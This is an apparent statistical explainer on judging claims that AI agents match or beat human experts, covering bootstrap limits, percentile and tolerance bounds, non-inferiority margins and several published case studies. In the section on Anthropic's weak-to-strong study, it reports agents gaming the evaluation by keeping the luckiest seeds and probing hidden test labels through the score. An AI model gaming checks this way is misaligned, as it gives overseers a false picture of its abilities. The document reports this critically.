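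*Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018) explains that the bootstrap fails for a maximum, such as the best expert's score, because no redraw can contain a value above the highest one observed. If three experts score 40, 50 and 70, the best score is 70 in 19 of the 27 possible redraws, 50 in seven and 40 in one, for an average of 63.7. The bootstrap therefore gives no chance of a best score above 70. But another three experts from the same population have an even chance of beating the first three's best score.

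More data does not fix the bootstrap's problem with the maximum. *CLT and Edgeworth Expansion for m-out-of-n Bootstrap Estimators of The Studentized Median* (2025) proves that the maximum of a bootstrap resample equals the observed maximum with probability 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ⁿ, where n is the sample size. This is 70% for three experts and still 63% for a very large sample. Drawing far fewer values than the sample contains works in large samples, but a sample of three is too small for this.

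### Unequal numbers across tasks

If the number of baseliners varies between tasks, the expected human standard is 58.5 on tasks with two baseliners and 65.4 on tasks with four, even if the tasks are equally hard. An agent may then look weaker on the tasks with more baseliners.

A standard taken from the middle of the group hardly moves with its size. The median baseline in *ARC-AGI-3*, for example, is the third-placed of four or five finishers, a choice meant to resist outliers. Among people able to complete the level, the third of four sits on average at the 40th percentile, the third of five at the 50th and the sixth of ten at the 45th. The best of four and the best of ten average the 80th and the 91st. (These percentiles are calculations.)

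Evaluators who prefer the best score can at least make it equally demanding across tasks. If one task has two baseliners and another has three, they can use a best-of-two standard for both by averaging the best scores from every possible pair of the three. For scores of 40, 50 and 70, the pairs have best scores of 50, 70 and 70, which average 63.3.

### TasteVal's design

TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn of P-Zero Research released in October 2026, compares AI models with the best of a few experts on machine learning research. It measures one part of what researchers call taste, which is how well someone chooses experiments for a given research problem and draws conclusions from them. Its eight tasks cover topics such as selecting training data, fine-tuning models and defending them against adversarial prompts. The tasks are secret, but a published example, not used in the benchmark, shows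 the format. In it, the researcher picks 500 million tokens (word fragments) from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, and the score depends on how well a small model trained on that selection predicts new text in all nine.

The person or model under test describes each experiment in words but never writes its code, which separates taste from programming skill. A separate AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, implements the experiment and reports the results. This agent isn't told whether its instructions come from a person or a model. Each person or model gets 40 hours of computation on one H100 graphics processor, within an overall limit of 120 hours. Thinking time doesn't count toward the 40 hours.

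Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks, who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. Each was paid to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. Each of the 20 AI models attempted each task six times.

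The average is three experts per task, but a minimum of two allows some tasks to have had several more than others.

### The compute multiplier

The main result is a "compute multiplier", the computation the experts need to reach a given score divided by the computation the model needs. Two attempts rarely end at the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the weaker one's final score. If the best expert finishes after 40 hours and the model passes the expert's final score after 20, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model finishes with a lower score after 40 hours, and the expert reached that score after 10, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean of the multipliers over a model's runs on each task, and then over tasks.

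The expert side of this ratio is a harder standard than any one person's attempt. For each score, it uses the least computation that any human attempt on that task needed to reach that score, according to an appendix. If one expert starts fast and another finishes best, the reference combines the first expert's start with the second's finish.

A direct comparison also has a limited range, because once a model passes the experts' best score, its multiplier depends only on how quickly it reached that score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, and convert the result using models that they can measure against both Opus 5.0 and the experts. In an invented example, a new model scores 1.5 against Opus 5.0, and a third model scores 0.9 against the experts and 0.6 against Opus 5.0. Opus 5.0 is then 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 times as efficient as the experts,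 so the new model's multiplier is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

The conversion assumes that the ratio between Opus 5.0 and the experts is the same at every score. The ratio varies up to ninefold from task to task, so Jaffe and Sherburn estimate it separately for each task. There are no human data beyond the experts' best score to check the assumption against.

### Opus 5.5 and the models around it

| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score relative to the experts' best (95% interval) |
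|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 (1.01 to 1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 (0.91 to 1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 (0.94 to 1.32) |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69 to 2.33) | 1.11 (0.91 to 1.35) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 (0.80 to 1.37) |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose interval for the compute multiplier lies entirely above 1, and Jaffe and Sherburn conclude that it significantly outperforms their expert baseline. In an analysis limited to six tasks, a version of Opus 5.0 that had to keep thinking between experiments also had an interval above 1, with a multiplier of 2.11 (1.47 to 2.96). The intervals for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra include 1, so either model could be less efficient than the experts' best attempts. Their intervals also overlap heavily with Opus 5.5's, and the table doesn't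 establish that Opus 5.5 is better than either.

In the last column, a naive solution scores 0 and the best expert's final solution scores 1. On this scale, Opus 5.5 leads by only 14%. It reaches the experts' level with less than half the computation and improves only modestly with the rest.

Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks, so their results come from seven. Scoring every model on the same seven tasks barely changes the two multipliers, which become 2.25 and 1.68. The size of the budget also makes little difference, since the multiplier of Opus 5.5 stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 when Jaffe and Sherburn cut every attempt short at various points from 10 hours onwards.

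### What the interval covers

The intervals come from a bootstrap with 1,000 resamples. Each resample draws tasks, then model runs within each task, and re-estimates the conversion between Opus 5.0 and the experts. The experts' results on each task stay fixed. However, no expert seems to have attempted more than one task, since 24 experts produced 24 attempts, so the intervals still include much of the random variation from which expert attempted which task.

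Keeping the human reference fixed was the better choice, because redrawing the experts as well would have biased the result in the models' favour. A redraw of three experts leaves out the best one 30% of the time and can never add a better one, so the reference would become weaker and every multiplier would rise.

A more serious problem is the small number of tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn write that multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks and that this variation causes most of the uncertainty. Percentile bootstrap intervals are too narrow with so few observations, whether people or tasks. On a log scale, the interval for Opus 5.5 extends about 0.67 either way, which implies a standard error of 0.34. Correcting this for seven tasks gives 0.37, and the t multiplier for six degrees of freedom is 2.45 instead of 1.96. The interval then runs from about 0.9 to 5.7, which includes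 1. This assumes that nearly all the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. Redrawing runs within tasks makes the published interval slightly too wide, which offsets a small part of the correction. Opus 5.5's lead over the best human attempts is therefore likely, but less certain than the published interval suggests.

Redrawing does not change the number of experts per task, so the interval describes a lead over the best of about three people, not the best of five or ten. A different number of experts would affect all tasks in the same direction. If the expert reference had been 15% more efficient on every task, reaching each score with 13% less computation, the multiplier for Opus 5.5 would fall to 2.00 and the published interval would run from 1.00 to 3.80.

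One more expert per task might have been enough. METR's spread for working times was 0.78 on the log scale. If experts' computational efficiency varies as much, going from three experts to four raises the expected reference by a factor of e to the power (1.03 − 0.85) × 0.78, or about 1.15. With a spread of 0.4 it would take five or six experts. At the larger spread, the best of about 22 experts per task would match the central estimate of 2.30. (These are calculations from a borrowed figure. Jaffe and Sherburn report a large variance in human performance, but METR measured people's time, not their use of computation.)

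Two trios of experts can also differ this much by chance, but the published interval already includes much of that variation. The 15% matters for changes that resampling the tasks cannot capture, such as recruiting a larger or slightly stronger group of experts.

### How far the result extends to experts

Comparing a model's average run with the best human attempt favours the humans. Consider a model that performs exactly like a randomly chosen recruit. With a spread of 0.78, it would have an expected multiplier of only 0.52 against the best of three, and with a spread of 0.4 it would have 0.71. A multiplier of 1 therefore already means that the model is considerably more efficient than the typical recruit. (The figures are e to the power −0.85 times the spread.)

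The claim that Opus 5.5 outperforms the typical recruit is therefore much safer than the claim that it outperforms the best of three. Even the corrected lower limit of about 0.9 is 1.8 times the typical recruit's level at the larger spread and 1.3 times at the smaller one. Opus 4.8, which falls short of the expert baseline at 0.84, may also be more efficient than the typical recruit. A fairer comparison would match the best of three experts with the best of three model runs. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate best-of-three results for models on six tasks, keeping the run with the best validation score, but their headline figures use the average run.

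Other features of the study may have held the humans back. The monitor that checks experiment descriptions rejected 5.6 proposals per human attempt, against 0.5 per run for Opus 5.5, mostly because the descriptions left out details the coding agent needed. Rejected proposals used no computation, and no human attempt ran out of overall time, so the effect on the multiplier was probably small. The ban on AI assistance could matter more. PaperBench's baseliners could use chatbots, and a researcher who works with one every day might need fewer experiments to reach the same score if allowed to use it.

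The results say little about the strongest researchers. If each task had three experts, the best attempts would on average lie at the 75th percentile of the recruiting pool, and the average over eight tasks would fall between about the 62nd and the 88th percentile 95% of the time. Only about two of the eight tasks would be expected to have had anyone from the top tenth of the pool. More tasks of the same design would make the baseline steadier, but it would settle at the 75th percentile. (These are calculations that assume independent draws from one pool.)

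How that pool compares with machine learning researchers in general depends on recruitment. For a baseline described as "expert", *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires a report to state participants' specific fields and their education or experience, and gives full credit only if the report also explains how the evaluator recruited them. The TasteVal recruits' relevant experience and former employers suggest that they were a strong group. But a list of employers doesn't show whether the people who accepted this work were typical of their colleagues, and a 15% difference in efficiency would be easy to miss.

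The tasks also limit the conclusion, because each came with a fast and reliable way to score a solution, which much real research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method from Opus 5.0 on four tasks, its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The experts in that comparison had worked with the scores available, so the lower figure doesn't show who would do better if neither side had them.

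## Placing an agent at a percentile of human experts

An evaluator can also place the agent at a percentile of experts, instead of comparing it with the best of a few. An agent at the 90th percentile outscores 90% of the expert population, so it has a 90% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen expert. This claim is stronger than "beats the average expert" and needs more evidence, because it depends on how the experts' scores are distributed as well as on their mean.

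Anyone reporting a percentile also has to state whether it refers to experts' single attempts or their true performance. The earlier example had a mean of 50, a total spread of 15 and a between-expert spread of 12. Assuming bell curves, an agent that always scores 70 would outscore 91% of single attempts but be better than 95% of the experts, because some attempts above 70 are lucky results from experts whose true performance is below 70. Baseliners usually make one attempt each, so the percentiles below refer to single attempts unless stated otherwise.

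### Beating every baseliner

An agent that performs like a randomly chosen expert will outscore all three baseliners on a task 25% of the time, the same rate as for the fourth expert in the earlier example. Testing several models makes it more likely that at least one will do this. With ten such models and the same three people, a model gets the top score 77% of the time (10/13).

Beating all n experts still gives a lower bound on the share of experts the agent outscores, without any assumption about the shape of the distribution. The bound comes from the Clopper–Pearson method used earlier, with wins in place of passes and the full 5% at the lower end. If the agent outscores a share p of experts, its chance of beating n independent experts is pⁿ. Setting pⁿ equal to 5% gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of 0.05^(1/n), which is 37% for three experts.

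If an agent has beaten all n experts it was compared with, a Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior gives its chance of beating the next one as (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 80% after three wins. The uniform prior amounts to treating the agent as a randomly chosen expert. Such an agent beats three experts with probability 1/4 and four with probability 1/5, so after beating three it beats the fourth with probability (1/5)/(1/4), or 80%.

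| Baseliners, all beaten | Chance of this for an agent like a random expert | 95% lower bound on the share beaten | Chance of beating the next expert, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 67% |
| 3 | 25% | 37% | 80% |
| 5 | 17% | 55% | 86% |
| 10 | 9% | 74% | 92% |
| 29 | 3% | 90% | 97% |

(These are calculations from the formulas above.)

The 80% and the 37% lower bound differ so much because the 80% averages over all the shares that are plausible after three wins, while the bound is close to the lowest of them. Someone betting on the next contest would want the average, but someone who wants assurance that the agent beats most experts needs the bound, which passes 50% only with a fifth straight win. A single loss lowers the bound sharply, to 34% for an agent that beats four experts out of five. The 80% also depends on the prior, and a reader who doubts that an agent resembles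 a random expert could reasonably start from a different one.

None of these figures depend on the margin of the win. An agent that leads the best of three baseliners by one point gets the same bound as one that leads by fifty. To use the margin, the evaluator has to assume something about how experts' scores are distributed.

### Five detectives and GPT-5

In *Watson & Holmes*, Leelawat and Griffin (2026) made that assumption for five people. They adapted a tabletop detective game in which players read a case's introduction, visit locations to collect clues, and answer questions such as how the victim died. In their version, each person or model plays alone and answers all the questions after the introduction and again after every location. The language model GPT-4.1 grades each answer from 0 to 3. The overall score is the average of the final score and the mean score over all stages, so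 it rewards early solutions as well as complete ones.

The five players were computer science undergraduates at University College London. After one practice case, they solved eleven scored cases with 37 questions in total, spending about an hour on each case. Their overall scores were 1.80, 1.61, 1.55, 1.29 and 0.89. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, averaged 2.10 over five complete runs. Leelawat and Griffin assumed that human scores follow a bell curve and placed GPT-5 at the 98th percentile, which they call "expert (top 5%) human level".

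The word "expert" here means a student at or above the 95th percentile of similar students, not a professional. The game also differs from research. It supplies all the evidence in a few thousand words, requires no specialist knowledge, and has a model answer for every question, whereas a researcher has to decide what evidence to collect, may spend weeks collecting it, and often has no answer to check against. We therefore can't infer GPT-5's research ability from its score. The statistical method still applies to research tasks, because it uses only the five human scores and the agent's score. If five machine learning PhDs and an agent got the same scores on a research task, the percentiles and their uncertainty would be the same.

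### From the 98th percentile to the 71st

The five players' mean is 1.43, and their squared distances from it add up to 0.495. Leelawat and Griffin's percentiles match a standard deviation of 0.315, the square root of one fifth of that sum. This puts GPT-5 2.14 standard deviations above the mean, at the 98th percentile. Dividing the sum by four, one less than the number of players, corrects for measuring the distances from the players' own mean instead of the population's. The standard deviation is then 0.352, and GPT-5 is 1.91 standard deviations above the mean, at the 97th percentile.

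This correction is small. A larger problem is that both calculations treat the mean and standard deviation of five students as if they were the population's. Neuropsychologists have the same problem when they compare one patient with a small group of healthy people. Rittmo and McIntosh, in *The R package singcar*, describe the methods developed for it and suggest studies of uncommon human expertise as another use. The basic formula is

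t = (agent's score − experts' mean) / (s × √((n + 1)/n))

The factor √((n + 1)/n) accounts for both the variance of the next expert's score around the population mean, σ², and the variance of the sample mean around it, σ²/n. For GPT-5, t is 0.672/(0.352 × 1.095), or 1.74. In Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, 92% of values lie below 1.74, so GPT-5 has an estimated 92% chance of outscoring the next student. The drop from 97% to 92% reflects the uncertainty in estimating the population's mean and spread from five people.

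This 92% is a good estimate of the share GPT-5 would outscore, but it doesn't guarantee that share, because it is an average over many possible populations, and in some of them the share is much smaller. R Documentation's *tolIntNormK*, a page on statistical software, warns that a prediction interval read as a guarantee about a share of the population usually has a confidence of only around 50%. For GPT-5, the confidence that the true share is at least 92% is about 67%.

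A tolerance bound provides a guarantee at a chosen level of confidence. *An Equation for One-Sided Tolerance Limits for Normal Distributions* (Link, 1985) describes its use in factories, where overestimating a product's lowest qualities would delay a necessary adjustment to a machine. Suppose GPT-5 outscores a share p of the student population. Its score is then z standard deviations above the population's mean, where z is the point on the bell curve with a share p below it. The gap in any sample of five students will differ from z because the sample has its own mean and standard deviation. The sample gap multiplied by √5 follows a noncentral t distribution, a version of Student's t shifted to the right, in this case by √5 × z. The lower bound is the share p at which a gap of 1.91 or more would occur only 5% of the time. That share is 71%, which corresponds to z = 0.55.

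In a population at that bound, GPT-5 would be only modestly better than the average student. The five players would have to be weaker than their peers, closer to each other in skill than their peers are, or both. Five random students are that unrepresentative often enough for the evaluator to worry about it.

| Calculation | GPT-5's percentile |
|---|---|
| Published estimate, dividing by five | 98th |
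| Dividing by four | 97th |
| Prediction for the next student | 92nd |
| 95% lower bound, bell curve assumed | 71st |
| 95% lower bound from beating five of five, no shape assumed | 55th |

(All but the first are calculations from the published scores. They cover only the sampling of people, for these 37 questions.)

The difference between the last two rows shows how much the evaluator gains by using the size of GPT-5's lead. This gain is only as reliable as the assumption of a bell curve.

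### Checking the bound against tables

An evaluator can check the 71% without software by using printed tables of tolerance factors, which engineers have long used. A factor is the number of sample standard deviations by which a score must exceed the sample mean to support a given percentile. GlobalSpec's *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 1* gives the following factors for five observations and 95% confidence.

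| Percentile to support | Factor for five people | Score an agent would need |
|---|---|---|
| 75th | 2.149 | 2.18 |
| 90th | 3.407 | 2.63 |
| 95th | 4.202 | 2.91 |

(The last column is a calculation from the players' mean and standard deviation.)

GPT-5's 1.91 is below the factor of 2.149 for the 75th percentile. The factor for the 50th percentile is 0.95, which is the one-sided t multiplier of 2.13 divided by √5. So 1.91 is about four fifths of the way from the 50th percentile's factor to the 75th's. On a normal curve, the 75th percentile is 0.67 standard deviations above the median. Four fifths of that distance is 0.54 standard deviations, which is just over the 70th percentile and close to the exact value of 71%.

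The last column suggests that the study could hardly have supported a claim about the top 5% at this confidence level. Leelawat and Griffin averaged the best score that any person or model run reached on each question, and they estimate from this that the highest achievable score is at least 2.45. An agent that matched the best answer to every question would still fall short of the 2.63 needed for the 90th percentile. The tolerance factor shrinks as the sample grows. An Illinois regulation, *Section 742.TABLE B Tolerance Factor (K)*, lists the same 4.202 for five samples and 1.868 for 150. With 150 students who had the same mean and standard deviation, GPT-5's lead would have been enough to support the 95th percentile.

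### The published interval

Leelawat and Griffin tried to account for the small number of players by bootstrapping. Resampling the five players gave an interval for GPT-5 from the 93rd to the 100th percentile. Resampling only the questions gave 90 to 100, and resampling players, questions and GPT-5's runs together gave 86 to 100. They concluded with 95% confidence that GPT-5 was at the 86th percentile or higher.

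The noncentral t distribution gives a much wider two-sided interval, from the 63rd percentile to above the 99th, when only the sampling of people is taken into account. Rittmo and McIntosh describe the method, but their formula for the limits divides by n where it should divide by √n. *A statistical method for single sample analysis of HumanMethylation450 array data*, a genetics paper, uses the right divisor in a worked example with ten controls. The case in that example is exactly one standard deviation below the controls' mean, and the limits are 0.21 and 1.75 standard deviations below it. By symmetry, an agent one standard deviation above the mean of ten experts has an estimated position at the 84th percentile, with an interval from the 58th to the 96th.

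The bootstrap interval for GPT-5 is too narrow because no redraw can include a student who scored above 1.80. Of the 3,125 possible redraws of the five students, the least favourable to GPT-5 has the highest-scoring student four times and the lowest-scoring once, and it still puts GPT-5 at the 91st percentile. (This calculation divides by five, as the published percentiles appear to do.) The bootstrap therefore rules out every population in which GPT-5 is at the 85th or 75th percentile.

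For an average model, the same bootstrap errs in the other direction, giving an interval that is too wide. GPT-4.1 scored 1.45, just above the players' mean, and its published interval from resampling people runs from the 1st percentile to the 82nd. The noncentral t interval runs from about the 21st percentile to the 83rd. Some resamples contain only similar, fairly high scores, such as those of the three best players. The standard deviation of those scores is tiny, so a model slightly below their mean appears worse than almost everyone.

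The bootstrap understates the uncertainty from people for GPT-5, so Leelawat and Griffin's finding that people and questions contribute roughly equally to the total uncertainty is doubtful. The 71% bound would also fall if it allowed for the choice of questions and GPT-5's variation from run to run.

### The weakest player and the missing tail

When a bell curve is fitted to the scores, low scores also affect the estimate of how rare a high score is. The weakest student, who scored 0.89, accounts for 58% of the sum of squared distances from the mean. If that student had scored 1.29, like the next weakest, the standard deviation would fall from 0.352 to 0.219, and the simple estimate for GPT-5 would rise from the 97th percentile to above the 99th.

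This matters because effort may have differed between the players. Those who took longer tended to score higher. The best player on each case earned double pay, which Leelawat and Griffin suspect discouraged players who saw little chance of winning. A bored student's low score is hardly evidence about how many students can score above 2.10, but it still affects the bell curve's estimate of that number.

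The assumed shape of the score distribution matters more at high percentiles. An agent three standard deviations above the mean is behind only one expert in 740 if scores follow a bell curve, but one in 55 if they follow an exponential distribution, which has a longer tail of high scores. Five scores are too few to tell which shape is right. Even if the population's mean and standard deviation are known exactly, Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution shape, guarantees only that an agent 1.91 standard deviations above the mean outscores at least 78% of the population.

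Human scores probably have tails that a bell curve fits badly more often on research tasks than in detective games. Take the earlier example in which one expert in ten spots a method that makes a task easy, and suppose the agent misses it but does everything else well. The agent cannot then be above the 90th percentile. But there is a 59% chance that none of five baseliners spots the method, and a bell curve fitted to their scores may well place the agent at the 99th percentile. The lower bound from beating all five baseliners is still valid here because it makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution.

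Tasks with a maximum score also cause problems. *Single case-control design for the study of the neuropsychological deficits and dissociations* applies Rittmo and McIntosh's basic formula to patients and warns that ceiling effects and skew considerably increase false positives when there are 20 or fewer controls. Transforming the scores cannot recover differences between people who all reached the maximum.

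### When a leaderboard supplies the distribution

An evaluator with hundreds of human scores on the same task can calculate the agent's percentile as the share of people it outscored, without fitting a curve. If the scores come from a random sample of 1,000 people, an estimate that places the agent at the 95th percentile has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points.

*MLE-bench* (2024), a set of 75 machine learning competitions from Kaggle, ranks an agent's submission on each competition's private leaderboard, which uses test data hidden from competitors, as if the agent had entered at the time. The sampling error is negligible for most competitions, and it is zero if the claim is only about the people who entered. But entrants chose to take part, and may be stronger or weaker than working researchers. *MLE-bench* also applies Kaggle's medal rules, which depend on rank and the number of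 teams. A gold medal requires finishing in the top 10 of 100 teams, but in the top 12 of 1,000, so the same medal can represent the 90th percentile or nearly the 99th.

*MLE-World* (2026), which trains a model to predict the results of machine learning experiments, reports the percentile instead, partly because 12 of its 17 tasks never yielded a gold medal. It also notes a weakness of percentiles: on a task of normalising English text, an accuracy of 0.964 is at the 6th percentile and 0.990 is at the 47th. When human scores cluster like this, a tiny technical improvement can look large because it moves the agent past two fifths of the field, and a small error in the agent's score can shift its rank by as much.

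*The FM Agent* (2025) reports that its agent did better than the median human submission on 51.56% of *MLE-bench* tasks. Based on the agent's medals, the paper suggests that it can exceed "the majority of human machine learning researchers" in specific, complex scenarios. The large Kaggle leaderboards behind these results support a claim about entrants in particular competitions. Extending that claim to researchers requires evidence that the entrants resemble them.

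Averaging an agent's percentiles on single tasks also doesn't give its percentile among experts ranked by their average scores. Few people are strong on every task, and according to *MLE-bench* only nine have ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions. In the earlier 20-task example, experts' scores on one task had a variance of 225, with 81 from general skill and 144 from luck and fit. An agent that scores 15 points above the average expert on every task is at the 84th percentile on each one. Averaging over the 20 tasks reduces the experts' standard deviation from 15 to 9.4 points (the square root of 81 + 144/20), because differences in luck and fit largely cancel, so the same agent is at the 94th percentile of experts' average scores. Evaluators can calculate this second percentile from separate task leaderboards only if they can follow the same people across competitions.

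## When the evidence supports "matches" or "beats" experts

Few published comparisons give a percentile with a bound. Most conclude that an agent "matches" or "beats" experts, which can mean three different things. Which meaning is justified depends on where the interval for the agent's lead lies, and that interval must include error from sampling people as well as from the agent's runs.

### Three verdicts

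An agent is superior to the experts if the whole interval lies above zero. It is non-inferior if the whole interval lies above minus the non-inferiority margin, which is the largest shortfall that would still count as being as good as the experts. The evaluator has to fix this margin in advance. An agent is equivalent if the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin.

With a margin of 10 points, some invented intervals would lead to these verdicts:

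| Interval for the agent's lead | Superior | Non-inferior | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 17 | yes | yes | no |
| −6 to 14 | no | yes | no |
| −7 to 5 | no | yes | yes |
| −8 to −2 | no | yes | yes |
| −30 to 10 | no | no | no |

The agent with the interval from −8 to −2 is clearly worse than the experts, but by less than the evaluator had decided would matter. The evaluator has to choose this margin before seeing the results, because afterward it is always possible to pick one just wide enough for the agent to count as matching the experts.

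"Beats" should mean superiority. "Matches" usually means non-inferiority, since few people would object if the agent were better than the experts. Equivalence is the right test when a difference in either direction would be a problem, such as when agents stand in for human participants in a study.

The usual way to test equivalence is with two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin. If each test has a 5% error rate, both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. Non-inferiority requires only the test against the lower end. Superiority claims usually rely on the 95% interval.

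### Why "no significant difference" is not a match

Suppose three experts average 50 points with a standard deviation of 15, and an agent averages 40 over so many runs that its own error is negligible. The difference is not significant (p = 0.37), but this does not show that the agent performs on a par with experts, because the 95% interval for the agent's lead runs from −47 to 27 points. With thirty experts who had the same mean and spread, the same 10-point shortfall would be highly significant (p = 0.001).

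With few experts, a test for a difference will miss most real differences. If experts' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 points, a test with three experts detects that an agent is 10 points worse only 11% of the time, and that it is 20 points worse only 27% of the time. An evaluator who treats every non-significant result as a match would therefore declare a match 73% of the time for an agent that is 20 points worse, and even more often with fewer experts.

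A non-inferiority test reverses this incentive, because a wide interval counts against the agent.

| Experts | Observed leads with "no significant difference" | Lead needed for non-inferiority, margin of 10 | Lead needed for superiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −37 to 37 | at least 15 | more than 37 |
| 9 | −12 to 12 | at least −1 | more than 12 |
| 30 | −6 to 6 | at least −5 | more than 6 |

(These are calculations from the t distribution, for an observed spread of 15 and an agent without error of its own.)

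With three experts, the 90% interval extends 25 points either way, so the agent has to lead by 15 points to show that it is no more than 10 points behind. An interval that wide cannot show equivalence, whatever the agent scores.

### Nine agents and two researchers

Wen and colleagues at Anthropic conclude that their agents "outperform human researchers". The task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered, where 0 means no improvement on the weak model and 1 means the strong model does as well as if it had learned from correct labels. The two researchers described earlier, who also co-wrote the study, reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

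The pair counts as a single result, so error bars from this study can't cover differences between researchers. The effort was also unequal. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, which would take the two researchers ten 40-hour weeks. The agents also started with the researchers' code and could submit unlimited solutions for scoring.

The researchers and the agents did slightly different work. The researchers tuned four existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. Each agent also started with a different research direction suggested by people. Anthropic reports that without those suggestions, the agents scored almost three times as high as the researchers, well short of the 0.97 they reached with them.

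Unlimited scoring also let agents game the evaluation. In an extreme case, an agent trained the same method with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one. Agents also worked out some of the hidden test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Anthropic disqualified the hacks it detected, and the best method did well on two new datasets, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. But one of the agents' better methods produced no significant improvement on a production model.

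The study supports only the claim that nine agents with far more time outscored one pair's tuned versions of existing methods. It doesn't show how well that pair, or any other, would have done with ten weeks and permission to invent new methods.

### Ideas from 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) compared agents with many more people. The agents searched for training methods that reduce unwanted behaviour, such as deception or giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, in small open models. For seven of these failures, 28 researchers contributed 30 ideas. They had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had up to eight hours to write a proposal. Chen and colleagues then implemented and scored the proposals, and the researchers could not revise an idea after seeing its score. The agents worked in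 teams of five for up to 48 hours and saw a score after every attempt.

The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. It took 6.4 hours on average, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 10.9 hours. That interval is based on the spread between the seven failures. Because mostly different people worked on each failure, it also includes much of the random variation in who proposed which idea.

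However, it doesn't correct for the unequal number of ideas. Power seeking had one human idea, while jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) had seven. On average, the best of seven ideas is at the 88th percentile of such ideas, and a single idea is at the 50th. The agents also took longest to get ahead on jailbreaks and deception, the two failures with the most human ideas. This fits the explanation that more human ideas set a higher standard, although seven failures are too few to be sure.

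A bigger problem is that the agents tried many methods, between 44 and 221 per failure. If their methods and the researchers' ideas were all independent draws from the same distribution, the agents would still have had the best one on all seven failures about 77% of the time. (With m agent methods and k human ideas, the agents' chance of having the best one on a single failure is m/(m + k), and 77% is the product over the seven failures.) Winning on all seven is therefore very weak evidence that an agent's typical idea is better than a researcher's.

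Feedback probably mattered as much as ideas. A method's score is the geometric mean of its improvements on three to five benchmarks, so failing to improve on just one makes the whole score zero. A method also scores zero if it damages the model's general abilities. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the check on abilities scored above zero. An agent that gets a zero can look for the cause and try again, but the researchers could not. Chen and colleagues recognise this and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They also note that the agents' figure is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

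In the same study, Chen and colleagues started 30 agent runs from the researchers' ideas and 30 without them. Both groups did about equally well, and they suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But they did not set a margin, which is the largest benefit that would be too small to matter. To show that guidance is unnecessary, they would have to set one and then show that the interval for the benefit excludes anything larger.

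The evidence still supports the claim that agents able to test about 150 methods find better ones than the best of a few untested proposals from researchers like these. The researchers came from a data company's pool of vetted experts, and Chen and colleagues warn that people at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas because they have greater incentives, resources and time.

### Reverse engineers and a margin of one point

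Only one of the five comparisons here set a non-inferiority margin. In that study, *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) tested agents on reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled form. They write, "A difference test cannot show that two groups are the same."

Doria and colleagues used two small programs, RPC and Secrets, which 48 people had analysed for an earlier study. A person or agent could earn up to seven points on each by explaining how the program works. Their human reference for each program was the ten people with the highest score per minute. Nine models made five runs each. The margin was one point, because even skilled people sometimes miss one item.

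The main comparison was between these top ten and the average of three leading commercial models.

| | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten people | 6.70 | 5.50 |
| Three commercial models | 5.20 | 5.07 |
| Models' lead | −1.50 | −0.43 |
| One-sided 95% lower bound | −2.21 | −0.92 |
| Within the margin of one point? | not shown | yes |

On RPC, the upper end of the same 90% interval is about −0.8, so the models as a group were worse than the top ten, though the shortfall may not have been more than one point. About three quarters of the variance in the estimated difference comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which averaged 2.2 points with a standard deviation of 2.2 across its five runs. Less than a fifth comes from the ten people.

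On Secrets, the interval runs from −0.92 to about 0.05, so the models were equivalent to the top ten within one point as well as non-inferior. It was a close call. The p-value of 0.029 passes at the 5% level that Doria and colleagues chose, but would have failed at 2.5%. (The upper ends of both intervals and the shares of variance are calculations from the published means and standard deviations.)

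A group average can hide strong members. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and the open model Kimi K3 were each non-inferior on both programs, after correction for 18 such tests. They also finished four to seven times as fast as the top people. None could have shown meaningful superiority on RPC, because the top ten averaged 6.7 out of 7, so an agent could lead by at most 0.3 points.

The one-point margin is reasonable but generous. The top ten's scores on RPC had a standard deviation of only 0.5, so an agent one point below their average would be two standard deviations behind. Such an agent could count as non-inferior and still score worse than nearly everyone in the reference group.

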